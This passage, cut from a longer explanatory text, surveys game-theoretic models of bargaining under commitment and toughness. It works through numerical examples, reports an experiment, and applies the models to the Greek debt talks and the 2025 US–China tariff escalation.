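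The earlier table fits a case of this kind. Suppose B has a 60% chance of winning a war over a territory worth 100, and A knows only that fighting would cost B something between 0 and 60. B will accept no less than 60 minus its cost, so its minimum lies between 0 and 60. If fighting would cost A 40, A's expected gain from war is zero, and its best demand is again 50. War follows one time in six, even though both sides would prefer some peaceful division.

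A weaker opponent does not necessarily make agreement more likely. Powell pointed out that it is more willing to accept any given offer but also faces larger demands. In his model, war is least likely when the expected outcome of fighting is roughly the existing division of territory. This contradicts both the view that an even balance of power is safest and the view that clear superiority by one side is safest. In lawsuits, if both parties care only about their average result, a stronger case for the plaintiff makes a trial more likely or leaves its likelihood unchanged.

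### When both sides choose how tough to be

In the examples so far, only A makes a demand. Rasmusen's working paper *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) lets both sides choose a level of toughness at the same time. A tougher side gets a larger share of any agreement but makes agreement less likely. The risk of breakdown rises gradually, unlike in the simultaneous demands described earlier, where bargaining is certain to break down once the demands exceed 100.

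In the simplest version, A chooses toughness *x* and B chooses toughness *y*. If they agree, A gets the fraction *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the surplus and B gets the rest. The probability of breakdown is (*x* + *y*)/12, up to a maximum of 1. With a surplus of 100, A's average share is:

100 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) × [1 − (*x* + *y*)/12] = 100 × [*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*/12]

A should become tougher until a little more toughness would no longer raise this amount. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives:

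*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1/12

B faces the same condition with *x* and *y* exchanged, so the two levels must be equal. Setting *y* = *x* gives 1/(4*x*) = 1/12, so *x* = 3. Each side gets half of any agreement, but the probability of breakdown is 6/12, or one half, so each expects only 25.

Neither side can improve on this alone. If B stays at 3 and A drops to 2, A's share of an agreement falls to 40% and its average falls to 23.3. If A goes up to 4, its share rises to 57%, but breakdown becomes more likely and its average is 23.8.

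Both sides would do better if both were less tough. If each chose a toughness of 1, bargaining would break down one time in six and each would average 41.7. But A could then raise its toughness to about 2.5 and average 50.6, while B's average would fall to 20.5. As in Chicken, each side can gain by exploiting the other's restraint, so neither can rely on the other to hold back.

The model leads to equal shares because the side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown. Suppose A chooses a toughness of 4 and B chooses 2, so that A would get two thirds of an agreement. At that point, extra toughness would benefit A at a rate of 2.8 per unit through a larger share, but the greater risk of breakdown would lose A 5.6 per unit. B would gain 5.6 and lose 2.8. A therefore eases off and B becomes tougher, and both are content only when they are equally tough.

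There would also be an equilibrium in which both sides were so tough that breakdown was certain, like the pair of demands for 100 described earlier. Rasmusen rules it out by assuming that toughness takes a tiny amount of effort, which nobody would spend on a negotiation that is bound to fail.

### How much depends on the straight line

The number 12 does not affect how often the sides fail to agree. If the probability of breakdown were (*x* + *y*)/24, each unit of toughness would add half as much risk, but each side would choose 6 instead of 3, and they would still fail to agree half the time. The failure rate depends on how sharply the risk rises, proportionally, as the sides get tougher.

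Rasmusen also considers breakdown probabilities that rise with a power *k* of total toughness, where *k* = 1 is the linear case. With a higher *k*, the first steps of toughness add little risk and later ones add much more. The probability of breakdown is then 1/(*k* + 1).

| Power *k* | Chance of breakdown | Each side's average share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 5 | 17% | 41.7 |
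| 20 | 5% | 47.6 |

The even split of any agreement depends much less on the formula than the one-half chance of breakdown does. Rasmusen derives the even split for any version in which the sides are alike, the risk of breakdown rises with toughness at a constant or increasing rate, and each increase in toughness adds less to a side's share. The one-half chance comes from the linear version and is not an estimate of how often real negotiations fail. The model also assumes that toughness brings a larger share and a greater risk, without explaining why.

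More bargainers make the problem worse. In the linear version, the chance of breakdown is two thirds with three parties and 90% with ten. Each party has a smaller share to lose, so most of the surplus it risks by being tough belongs to the others.

Both sides do better if a breakdown only delays agreement. Suppose they try again after each failure, and each discounts later gains at 5% a round. Both then choose a higher toughness, about 4.9 each, and fail to agree in 82% of rounds. Each still expects the equivalent of 41 today, compared with 25 when a single failure ends the bargaining. A side that discounts the future more heavily than the other chooses less toughness and gets a smaller share.

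### Risk aversion and bargaining skill

The calculations so far assume that each side cares only about its average share. A risk-averse bargainer prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. In the example with an unknown minimum, a demand of 50 adds only 1.7 to A's average share, so even a moderate dislike of risk is a reason to stay closer to the safe demand of 40.

In Rasmusen's model, the more risk-averse side gets the smaller share. Suppose A would accept as little as 14 for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing, while B hardly minds risk. A then chooses a toughness of about 1.6 and B about 2.8, so A gets 37% if they agree. (The paper's table lists 23%, which does not match the toughness levels beside it.) If A were less risk-averse and would accept no less than 38 instead of the same gamble, A's share would be 47%.

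Rasmusen attributes the effect partly to the bolder side becoming tougher in response. In these figures, B's toughness instead falls slightly, from 3.0 to 2.8, so A's smaller share comes from A's own restraint. A's caution also reduces the chance of breakdown from 50% to 37%, so A's average falls only from 25 to about 23, while B's rises from 25 to about 40. If both sides were as cautious as A, each would choose 1.1, bargaining would break down 18% of the time, and each would average about 41.

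The sides may also differ in skill, which Rasmusen describes as the ability to push hard with less danger of wrecking the deal. Rasmusen uses a different formula for the risk here. When the two sides are equally skilled, talks break down 60% of the time and each side averages 20. If one side is skilled enough to get 80% of any agreement, both become tougher and talks break down 72% of the time. The skilled side's average rises only to 22, while the other side's falls to less than 6.

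## What happens when both sides commit

In Schelling's example of the crossed letters, two parties swear incompatible oaths and lose a deal that both wanted. Sensible people might not get into this position. A bargainer who foresaw the danger might not sign, or might swear to a modest demand that left the other side room to agree.

The economist Vincent Crawford modeled the problem formally in 1982. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) builds on his work. In its model, both sides may try to commit to the whole surplus even though they fully understand the danger.

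### Commitments that never fail

Two sides have 100 to divide. Each makes a single choice without knowing the other's. It can stay flexible, or it can pay a small cost *c* to commit to a demand. For now, suppose that every commitment holds. The result depends on who has committed:

- If both sides are flexible, they divide the surplus in whatever way they both expect, here evenly.
- If one side has committed and the other is flexible, the committed side gets its demand and the other accepts the rest, even if nothing is left.
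- If both have committed and their demands add up to more than 100, bargaining breaks down.

Ellingsen and Miettinen work out what rational bargainers would do by removing strictly dominated choices. A choice is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the opponent does. Removing some choices can make others dominated, because both sides can then ignore the removed ones. Pei (2025) summarises their two-step argument in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*.

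The first step removes every commitment to 50 or less. A flexible side gets 50 against a flexible opponent and whatever is left against a committed one. A commitment to 50 or less can't improve on either result, and it costs *c*.

After that, every remaining demand is above 50, so any two commitments clash and a moderate demand no longer makes agreement more likely. Suppose A considers committing to 80, which would bring 80 from a flexible opponent and nothing from a committed one. A could instead commit to 100 with probability 0.8 and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible opponent, that brings 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 on average. Against a committed opponent, it brings at least 0, and A pays the cost of committing only 80% of the time. The gamble is better in both cases, and the same reasoning rules out every other demand between 50 and 100.

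Each side is left with two choices, to demand everything or to stay flexible. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B commits to 100 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 100** | −*c*, −*c* | 100 − *c*, 0 |
| **A stays flexible** | 0, 100 − *c* | 50, 50 |

This is Chicken again, and it has three equilibria. In two of them, one side commits and takes everything, while the other gets nothing and would only lose *c* by committing too. In the third, neither side knows whether the other will commit. If B commits with probability *p*, A is indifferent between committing and not committing when 100(1 − *p*) − *c* = 50(1 − *p*), which gives 1 − *p* = *c*/50.

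With a cost of 1, each side therefore commits 98% of the time, bargaining breaks down 96% of the time, and each side expects to gain only 1. With a cost of 5, the chance of breakdown falls to 81% and each side expects to gain 5. A lower cost of commitment thus makes breakdown more likely and leaves both sides worse off. Breakdown is also much more likely here than in the earlier game of Chicken, where it happened 36% of the time, because a side that yielded in Chicken still got 20.

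In an earlier paper on the same problem, *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded that efficient compromises were unattainable. They also concluded that the only workable alternative to conflict was a very unequal relationship in which one side had authority over the other.

### Commitments that may fail

Real commitments often fail. A union's members may turn out less angry than its officials hoped, or new facts may give a government an excuse to retreat. Suppose each side's attempt to commit holds with probability *q*, independently of the other's, and a side whose attempt fails becomes flexible. The cost *c* is small enough to ignore for now.

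If only A attempts to commit to 100 and *q* is 0.5, A gets everything half the time and an even split otherwise. A expects 75 and B expects 25. If both attempt it, four cases are equally likely:

- Both commitments hold, and bargaining breaks down.
- Only A's holds, and A gets 100.
- Only B's holds, and B gets 100.
- Neither holds, and each gets 50.

Each side expects (100 + 50)/4 = 37.5. For any *q*, both commitments hold with probability *q*², so the two sides together expect 100(1 − *q*²) and each expects 50(1 − *q*²).

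| | B attempts | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A attempts** | 37.5, 37.5 | 75, 25 |
| **A stays flexible** | 25, 75 | 50, 50 |

The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than Chicken, because each side does better by attempting to commit whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If B attempts to commit, A expects only 100(1 − *q*)/2 from staying flexible, or 25 when *q* is 0.5.

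A loses nothing by committing too. If B's commitment holds, A gets nothing either way, because either B takes the whole surplus or both commitments hold and breakdown destroys it. If B's commitment fails, A gets 100 if it committed and 50 if it stayed flexible.

| Chance *q* that an attempt holds | Chance of breakdown if both attempt | Each side's average if both attempt | Average for a side that stays flexible while the other attempts |
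|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 49.5 | 45 |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5 | 25 |
| 90% | 81% | 9.5 | 5 |
| 99% | 98% | 1 | 0.5 |

Asking for less than 100 doesn't help either. A flexible opponent will accept any demand, and a committed opponent, having demanded more than half, will reject every demand still under consideration. Ellingsen and Miettinen therefore found that when *q* is below 1, the only outcome is that both sides attempt to take everything. Conflict follows with probability *q*², as in the model of Baliga and Sjöström.

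There are three outcomes when commitments are certain but only one when they are nearly certain, provided that committing costs less than it gains. Against an opponent who attempts to commit, a side gains 50*q*(1 − *q*) by attempting it too. That is 12.5 when *q* is 0.5, but only about 0.5 when *q* is 0.99. If committing costs 1, a side facing a 99% reliable commitment should therefore stay flexible, and the game is Chicken again.

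Mutual commitment need not hurt both sides. Suppose two flexible sides would have divided the surplus 80–20 in A's favour. If both attempt to commit and *q* is 0.5, A expects 45 and B expects 30. Their combined payoff falls by 25, but B does better than the 20 it would have received if both had stayed flexible. A weak party may therefore have good reason to start attempts at commitment that a strong party would rather avoid.

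### What the result depends on

The cost of committing matters even though it is small. Suppose committing were free and both sides attempted to commit to 50, so that bargaining never broke down. A could try for 100 instead. When A's commitment held, A would gain 50 if B's had failed and lose 50 if B's had held too. Trying for 100 is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is below one half. Without the cost, reliable commitments to an even split could survive, because each would deter the other side from demanding more. Dutta finds the same threshold in a related model.

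Even a tiny cost of committing undermines an arrangement in which both sides commit to half. If B is expected to commit to 50, A can get 50 without committing and avoid the cost. Ellingsen and Miettinen get similar results without a cost, but only by also ruling out choices that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. This requires bargainers to reject a commitment to half because of a slight disadvantage that might never matter.

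The size of the demand also matters. Suppose neither side can commit to more than 70, perhaps because its own public would not support a larger claim. A flexible side now keeps 30 when the other's commitment holds. If it also attempts to commit, it gains 20 when the other's commitment fails but loses that 30 when the other's commitment holds. The attempt is worthwhile only when 20(1 − *q*) is greater than 30*q*, or when *q* is below 0.4. When commitments are more reliable than that, one side can attempt to take 70 while the other does best to stay flexible, and negotiations don't break down.

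Dutta questions another assumption, that the chance of a commitment holding does not depend on the bargainer's demand. In his model, an extreme demand makes the opponent less willing to concede, and disagreement often disappears.

### What people did in an experiment

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested whether people use commitments as aggressively as the theory predicts. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargained in pairs over 12 euros. Each student played 16 rounds, always in the same role and never twice with the same person. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so an agreement was worth 10 euros more to the pair as a whole.

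The researchers compared three versions of the game, with 96 students in each. One was an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the responder secretly stated the lowest offer she would accept. In another, the responder could first commit to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the third, both players committed at the same time and learned each other's commitments before the proposer made an offer. Commitments cost nothing and were always binding.

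If both players care only about money, the responder should commit to 10 euros in both commitment games, leaving the proposer with 2. The proposer should not commit, because he makes the final offer and can wait to take whatever the responder's commitment leaves. Committing beforehand gains him nothing and may clash with the responder's commitment.

No responder committed to 10 euros. The most common commitment was 6, the even split. When only the responder could commit, some asked for more than half, and about a fifth of commitments stayed above half throughout. When both could commit, responders asked for slightly less, and proposers also committed to the even split, although they had no reason to. By the final rounds, nearly all commitments on both sides were for 5 or 6 euros, and clashes had almost disappeared.

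The commitment games also produced more agreements than the ultimatum game. By the end, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit and 26 points more likely when both could. Responders were then earning around 6 euros a round in the commitment games, compared with about 3.6 in the ultimatum game, while proposers earned about the same in all three games. The responders' extra money therefore came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed.

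A taste for fairness explains part of this, but not why proposers in the ultimatum game claimed much more than half while responders with the same kind of power did not. Chlaß and Miettinen also considered whether people were making mistakes, with costly ones less frequent. That fits the responders' behaviour but not the proposers' commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen preferred two other explanations. People may reward an opponent who leaves them good options, or they may care about having as much freedom to choose as the other side.

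The experiment is good evidence that people with secure commitments don't automatically demand everything. It does not test the *q*² result, because no commitment could fail. When commitments are free and certain, demands of 6 euros each are also a Nash equilibrium, and 6 is an obvious focal point. The students had 16 rounds to find it, whereas two governments in a crisis may have only one.

People may also pay less attention to the risk of a clash than the theory assumes. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the proposer could commit too, and responders sometimes learned of this before committing themselves. Learning this did not change what the responders did.

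### When more than two parties must agree

When more than two parties negotiate, the voting rule matters a great deal. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) analyses a group that divides a surplus over repeated rounds. At the start of each round, every member can try to commit to a minimum share, and each attempt holds with probability *q*. A randomly chosen member then proposes a division, and the others vote. If too few accept, the group loses some of the value through delay and starts again with new commitments.

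Suppose three members must all agree, and each values a unit in the next round at 0.9 units now. With *q* at 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which each attempts to commit to about 42. Waiting for the next round is worth the equivalent of 29 today to each member. If only one responder's commitment holds, the proposer can give that responder 42, give the other 29, and keep 29. If both hold, the proposer would have to give them 84 in total and keep only 16, so the proposer prefers to wait.

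Neither responder gains by asking for less. If the other is committed to 42, a responder would have to ask for no more than 29 to save the deal, and she can expect that much by waiting. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists when everyone must agree, however many members there are.

Larger groups suffer much longer delays. In the most aggressive equilibrium, each member bets that everyone else's commitment will fail. With the same figures as before:

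| Members | Chance of agreement in each round | Value of the surplus left after delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 97 |
| 5 | 31% | 82 |
| 10 | 2% | 17 |

How much is lost depends on how long each round takes. If rounds were short enough that the ten members valued a unit in the next round at 0.99 instead of 0.9, about 67 of the 100 would remain.

A better equilibrium may also exist. With three members, each could try to commit to 35. The proposer would still get 30 if both responders' commitments held, so they would agree at once. A responder who asked for 40 instead would gain 5 if the other responder's commitment failed and lose 5 if it held, so she does better by asking for 40 when *q* is below one half. Below that level, every equilibrium involves some delay. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) report in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* that the reliability needed to avoid delay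 rises with the number of members.

The problem disappears when the group can act without one of its members. If two votes out of three are enough, the proposer needs only one responder and picks the one who asks for less. A responder who asks for 45 loses her place to one who asks for 44, and the competition continues until neither asks for more than she could expect to get by waiting. Miettinen and Vanberg found no inefficient equilibrium under any rule short of unanimity. This holds even when all but one member must agree, because nobody wants to be the one left out.

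Under majority rule in the three-member example, however, the proposer gets 70, one responder gets 30, and the other gets nothing. Before they know who will propose, each member can expect a third of the surplus, but unanimity protects every member from a deal that makes it worse off. The model covers only the division of a fixed surplus, so it accounts for losses from delay but not for the harm a majority might do to a minority.

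Miettinen and Vanberg apply the result to the European Union, where officials have proposed replacing unanimity with qualified majorities for more decisions. They also mention Turkey's public demands when Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, which required every member's consent. Dropping unanimity doesn't help in every negotiation, because two parties can't outvote each other and a treaty to end a war is of little use without the main combatants.

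### When one deal sets a precedent for the next

Aggressive commitments are less attractive if the same two parties will bargain again and today's division becomes the starting point for tomorrow's. In Pei's model of this situation, two players have a new surplus to divide each period, and each can stay flexible or commit to a demand at a small cost. Clashing commitments destroy that period's surplus. If both players are flexible, they repeat the last division they carried out.

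Repetition alone doesn't solve the problem. Pei shows that if the division between flexible players changes over time for reasons they can't influence, any player who commits demands the whole surplus, as in the single-round model. But if that division follows the precedent of the players' own earlier deals, there are equilibria in which they commit to equal shares in almost every period. This requires players to be patient and commitment to reduce their payoffs only slightly.

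A commitment to half now protects a valuable precedent. Suppose the precedent is 50–50 and B demands everything. A gets nothing this period whether A is flexible or has committed to half. But flexibility leaves A with a precedent of zero for the next period, while commitment leads to a clash that keeps the precedent at 50–50.

The value of the precedent can be far larger than a single period's surplus. If both players discount the future by 5% a period, an extra 50 in every later period is worth 950 today. Pei finds that very patient players with a precedent close to 100 can expect nearly the whole surplus from then on, and those with an even precedent can expect about half. Taking those values as exact gives a rough idea of how the equilibrium works when a commitment costs 1:

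- A player who is flexible instead of committed to half saves 1, but loses 950 if the other demands everything. The two balance if the other does so about 0.1% of the time.
- A player who demands everything instead of half gains 1,000 if the other is flexible, and loses 50 if the other has committed to half. The two balance if the other is flexible about 5% of the time.

Each player therefore commits to half in about 95% of periods, and clashes are rare. The commitment is worth its cost because there is a small chance that the other side will demand everything. By contrast, in the single-round model with the same cost, the symmetric equilibrium ended in breakdown 96% of the time.

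Pei also requires that the players never rely on wasting a large part of the surplus as a punishment, since they would have reason to renegotiate instead. This makes the good equilibria more believable, but the model also has equilibria in which much of the surplus is lost. Precedents can't explain the even splits in Jena, where no pair met twice.

The result depends on the players being able to survive a clash. In Pei's model, when a negotiation fails, the players lose that period's surplus but their relationship continues, as it might after a short strike. If a war destroyed one of the parties, there would be no later bargains in which a precedent could matter.

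## Commitments that can be withdrawn or wear off

In the models so far, chance determined whether a commitment held. But the union officials in Schelling's example could still choose to sign for less than $2 if they were willing to risk their jobs. Muthoo (2009), in *Commitment Tactics*, calls this a partial commitment, one that the bargainer can revoke by accepting a loss. Other commitments fade on their own, for example when the public loses interest in a dispute.

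### When each side's cost of retreat is private

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modelled revocable commitments as a two-stage game. Both sides first announce demands simultaneously, before they know what backing down would cost them. If the demands add up to more than the surplus, each side learns its own cost of backing down, but not the other's, and decides whether to hold its demand or back down. If both hold, bargaining breaks down.

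The game proved intractable when the cost could take any value in a range. Crawford therefore concentrated on a simpler case, in which backing down costs either nothing or more than any deal is worth. Dutta gives a version that is easy to work through. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of a prohibitive cost, and two sides that both back down meet halfway between their demands. In one equilibrium, both demand 60:

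- In 64% of cases neither side is committed, so both back down and get 50.
- In 32% of cases only one side is committed. It gets 60 and the other gets 40.
- In 4% of cases both are committed, and bargaining breaks down.

Each side expects 48, so both would prefer to ask for 50 and agree at once. But if B asks for 50, A can ask for 60 and expect 52.8, because A gets 60 when only A is committed and 55 when neither is.

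A has no reason to ask for more than 60 when B demands 60. If A asked for 70, an uncommitted B could expect 42 by backing down and 48 by holding, so B would hold in every case and A would average only 32.

The danger of a clash can make both sides more moderate. If the chance of a prohibitive revoking cost is 80% instead of 20%, an even split is stable, because a side that demanded 60 while the other demanded 50 would average only about 20. Crawford found that breakdown is possible in every equilibrium when high revoking costs are unlikely enough. In Dutta's version, the threshold is a probability of one half. But commitments that are more likely to hold are not always safer, because at 80% there is also an equilibrium in which both sides demand 90 and bargaining breaks down 64% of the time.

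Dutta also asked what would happen if both sides learned each other's costs before deciding whether to hold firm. If the costs are still either zero or prohibitive, both sides demanding everything remains an equilibrium. But if intermediate costs are possible and both sides learn the costs almost exactly, breakdown disappears when the two face the same cost, or when their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough.

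The difference comes from the intermediate costs. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, A demands 80, B demands 60, and backing down would cost either side 10. A would keep 30 after accepting B's offer, while B would keep only 10 after accepting A's. Because B has less to gain by backing down, A expects B to hold firm and backs down itself, so the side with the more moderate demand wins.

### When both sides know the cost

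*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) assumes that both sides know from the start the costs of backing down from a demand, and that a larger retreat costs more. If their demands are incompatible, the sides settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of their gains over breakdown. Each side's gain is measured after subtracting the cost of its retreat.

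Suppose A loses 2 for every unit it retreats from its demand and B loses 1. The only equilibrium is for A to demand 60 and B to demand 40. In general, if the costs per unit are *a* and *b*, A's share is:

100 × (1 + *a*)/(2 + *a* + *b*)

An even split would not last. Suppose B asks for 50 and A asks for 55. If A gets its 55, B has 45 minus a revoking cost of 5, and the product of their gains is 55 × 40 = 2,200. If they settle on 50 each, A has 50 minus a revoking cost of 10, and the product is only 40 × 50 = 2,000. The solution therefore gives A the full 55. But A cannot gain by asking for more than 60. If it asked for 65 against B's 40, it would get about 62, lose about 7 to the revoking cost and be left with 55.

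Side A gets more because retreating would hurt it more, although neither side retreats in equilibrium. Muthoo showed more generally that the equilibrium is unique and that a side's share rises with its marginal revoking cost, the added penalty for conceding a little more.

The model is less informative about whether bargaining will succeed. The Nash bargaining solution always selects an agreement, so Muthoo's assumptions rule out breakdown after a clash. Dutta (2012) reports in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* that Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar replaced this rule with a series of alternating offers. In their model, the sides avoided all waste only in the limit of perfect patience.

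Some experimental evidence supports the value of a high revoking cost. In the 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, responders chose a minimum offer and a cost of backing down from it, and the proposer saw both. Chlaß and Miettinen report that proposers conceded more when the cost was high enough to make the minimum credible, but that many responders chose a lower cost.

### Why an extreme demand commits the opponent

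Dutta's thesis combines Muthoo's known, rising costs with Crawford's second stage, in which each side must hold or accept the other's offer. Take the same costs of 2 and 1 per unit, and suppose both sides expect an 80–20 division in A's favour. B can ask for 45 instead of 20, so that the demands exceed the surplus by 25:

- If B backed down, it would get 20 and pay 25, which is worse than breakdown. B therefore holds.
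- If A backs down, it gets 55 and pays 50. The remaining 5 is better than nothing, so A concedes.

A's demand for 80 fails because it leaves B nothing worth retreating to, while B's demand for 45 works because it leaves A a little room to retreat. B could not do the same at 70–30, because it would have to demand more than 60 before retreat became worse than breakdown, and A would concede only to a demand below about 53.

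With these costs, A's share can be anything from 50 to 75. The range moves in A's favour as A's cost rises and narrows as both costs rise together.

| A's cost per unit conceded | B's cost per unit conceded | A's possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 to 67 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 to 75 |
| 20 | 10 | 65 to 68 |
| 200 | 100 | 66.4 to 66.8 |

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extends the game to any number of rounds. If both sides hold, they lose some value through delay and make new demands in the next round. Dutta first considers bargainers who know each other well enough to abandon any plan if another plan they would be willing to follow is better for both. They agree immediately, and if they are equally patient, the possible shares are the same as in the table.

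### What happens as retreat becomes very costly

As the revoking costs grow without limit, only one division remains. It is the Kalai bargaining solution, named after the game theorist Ehud Kalai, which fixes a ratio between the two sides' gains and gives both as much as that ratio allows. In Dutta's model, the ratio depends on relative revoking costs and relative patience:

A's gain / B's gain = (A's revoking cost / B's revoking cost) × (B's loss from waiting / A's loss from waiting)

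If A's cost of revoking a commitment is twice B's and they are equally patient, A gets two thirds of the surplus. If each round of waiting also reduces the surplus's value by 10% for B but only 5% for A, A gets 80%, four times B's share.

Dutta uses an example from Kalai to show how the Kalai solution differs from the Nash bargaining solution. Two equally patient people, A and B, have the same revoking costs and divide 100 chips. If each chip is worth $1 to both of them, they get 50 chips each under either solution. If each chip is instead worth $3 to A and $1 to B, the Nash solution still splits the chips 50–50, so A gets $150 and B gets $50. The Kalai solution gives A 25 chips and B 75, so each gets $75. A now has more to lose from breakdown, but A's revoking cost per chip hasn't changed, so B can more easily make A concede.

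A slight possibility of retreat is enough to single out one division, even if retreat is heavily penalized. If neither side could ever back down within a round, any division and even endless disagreement could be an equilibrium, as with the simultaneous demands described earlier. Dutta's result also depends on the two sides being able to abandon bad plans together, which strangers may not manage.

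### When the sides delay

Delay can occur if the bargainers follow a timetable, perhaps because custom leads them to expect an agreement only in a later round. Until then, both demand so much that neither wants to accept the other's offer. The delay cannot last indefinitely, because if the agreement is too far off, waiting is worth so little that one side can get the other to concede by lowering its demand somewhat.

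Let *δ* be the value today of one unit in the next round. A delay of *n* rounds is possible only if:

(*a* + *b*)/*δ*ⁿ ≤ *a* + *b* + *ab*

With costs of 2 and 1 and a *δ* of 0.9, the condition becomes 3/0.9ⁿ ≤ 5, so the delay can last at most four rounds, after which the surplus is worth 66 in today's terms. With costs of 20 and 10, the delay can last up to 19 rounds, after which the surplus is worth 14. Higher revoking costs therefore make the outcome more predictable for bargainers who agree at once, but allow those who follow a timetable to waste more of the surplus.

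The lowest demands that can sustain a delay fall as the agreement approaches. If the sides with costs of 2 and 1 expect to settle on 60–40, they are:

| Rounds before agreement | A's lowest demand | B's lowest demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 | 95 |
| 3 | 84 | 83 |
| 2 | 77 | 70 |
| 1 | 69 | 56 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 |

This resembles the gradual concessions common in real negotiations. But the table gives only minimums, and both sides could also demand everything until the last round.

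In the model, a negotiator loses by retreating within a round but not by retreating between rounds. Dutta justifies this assumption by suggesting that the public notices when a negotiator openly accepts the other side's offer, but may not notice a softer position at the next meeting. In talks with the United States between 1985 and 1988, Canada publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters of its Arctic archipelago. Canadians came to see the dispute as a challenge to that sovereignty, which left their negotiators little room for compromise. In a later round the negotiators avoided the sovereignty question, which made it easier to retreat from the earlier demand. The assumption is less plausible where opponents and journalists carefully record earlier promises.

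### Red lines that few people believe

In February 2015 the new Greek government began negotiating with its creditors. On 15 May the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, repeated that the government would not back down on pensions and labour law. On 13 July he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed nearly all of its "red lines" in return for a rescue package of €86 billion. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why a government would make such announcements when most observers doubt them.

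In Tatur's model, each side makes a proposal and tries to commit to it, with only a small chance of success. The other side sees the attempt but doesn't know whether it worked. If both attempts fail, the two sides settle between their proposals. The model is close to the earlier example with private revoking costs, where a 20% chance of commitment led both sides to demand 60. With a 5% chance, each demands 52.5 and bargaining breaks down only once in 400 cases.

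If a side demanded no more than it expected to receive, the compromise would shift towards its opponent. As the chance of commitment approaches zero, the result approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which here is an even split. But the relative strength of the two commitments still matters, however weak both are. If A has a 3% chance of being committed and B a 1% chance, and they are otherwise alike, A gets about three quarters of the surplus.

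Tatur's other example fits the usual pattern of a wage dispute. In 2015, the metalworkers' union IG Metall demanded a 5.5% raise in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, and the employers offered 2.2%. They settled on 3.4%, somewhat closer to the employers' offer. The pattern depends on the assumption that the opening proposals determine the compromise. Crawford instead fixed in advance what two sides would get if both backed down, so very weak commitments hardly affected the division. The Greek case cannot show which assumption is better, because nobody knows what terms Greece would have received without its red lines.

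### Commitments that decay

In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) return to commitments that bargainers can't revoke at will, but let them lapse at random times. A side whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The two sides begin with incompatible commitments and fight a war of attrition, which ends when one side's commitment lapses and that side accepts the other's terms. Those terms are more equal when commitments lapse sooner on average.

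In a simplified example, two sides bargain over a surplus of 100. Each side's commitment lapses at a rate of 10% a month, and delay reduces the value of the surplus at 5% a month. While both are committed, the present value of the surplus is 100 × 20/(20 + 5) = 80, and each side expects half, or 40. A side whose commitment has just lapsed could commit again and expect 40, so the other side must offer it at least 40 to end the dispute.

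| Rate of lapse per month | Division when one side gives way | Value of the surplus after delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86–14 | 29 |
| 5% | 67–33 | 67 |
| 10% | 60–40 | 80 |
| 50% | 52–48 | 95 |

When commitments are durable, a side loses little by giving up its chance to hold out, because it would probably have to wait a long time to win. If commitments decay faster, the dispute is shorter and holding out becomes more attractive. In the full model, the side that is more patient, more firmly committed or less averse to risk gets the larger share on average. As in the 2008 model, the chance that a commitment lapses doesn't depend on how much the bargainer has demanded.

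Delay disappears if every commitment expires at the end of the round and the sides take turns to make offers. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both sides can commit to a minimum share before each offer, at a small cost that rises with the share. As in the Jena experiment, the proposer has nothing to gain by committing, so the responder commits to the most that the proposer would give up to avoid another round. With many possible rounds, a negligible cost of committing and a *δ* of 0.9, the proposer gets about 47 and the responder 53. Without commitments, these shares are reversed. Commitments may work this way when a government gives its negotiators new instructions before every meeting.

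### The US–China tariffs of April and May 2025

In 2025 the United States and China took firm positions on tariffs and withdrew from them within weeks. On 2 April President Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 20% he had already imposed that year over the fentanyl trade. China announced its own 34% tariff on American goods on 4 April. On 7 April Trump threatened to add 50 percentage points unless China withdrew its retaliation. China refused, and both sides then raised their rates twice.

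| Announced in 2025 | US tariff on Chinese goods | Chinese tariff on US goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 April | 54% | 34% |
| 8–9 April | 104% | 84% |
| 9–11 April | 145% | 125% |
| 12 May | 30% | 10% |

The American figures include the 20% tariff imposed over fentanyl, and both columns exclude older and product-specific tariffs. When China announced its last increase, it said American goods could no longer sell there at such rates and that it would ignore any further U.S. increases.

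Both governments kept up their demands in public. On 24 April China's commerce ministry called on the United States to cancel all its unilateral tariffs, and on 7 May Trump said he would not lower the 145% rate to get China to negotiate. But on 11 April he had exempted smartphones and computers from most of the new tariffs, and on 22 April he had said the rate would come down substantially.

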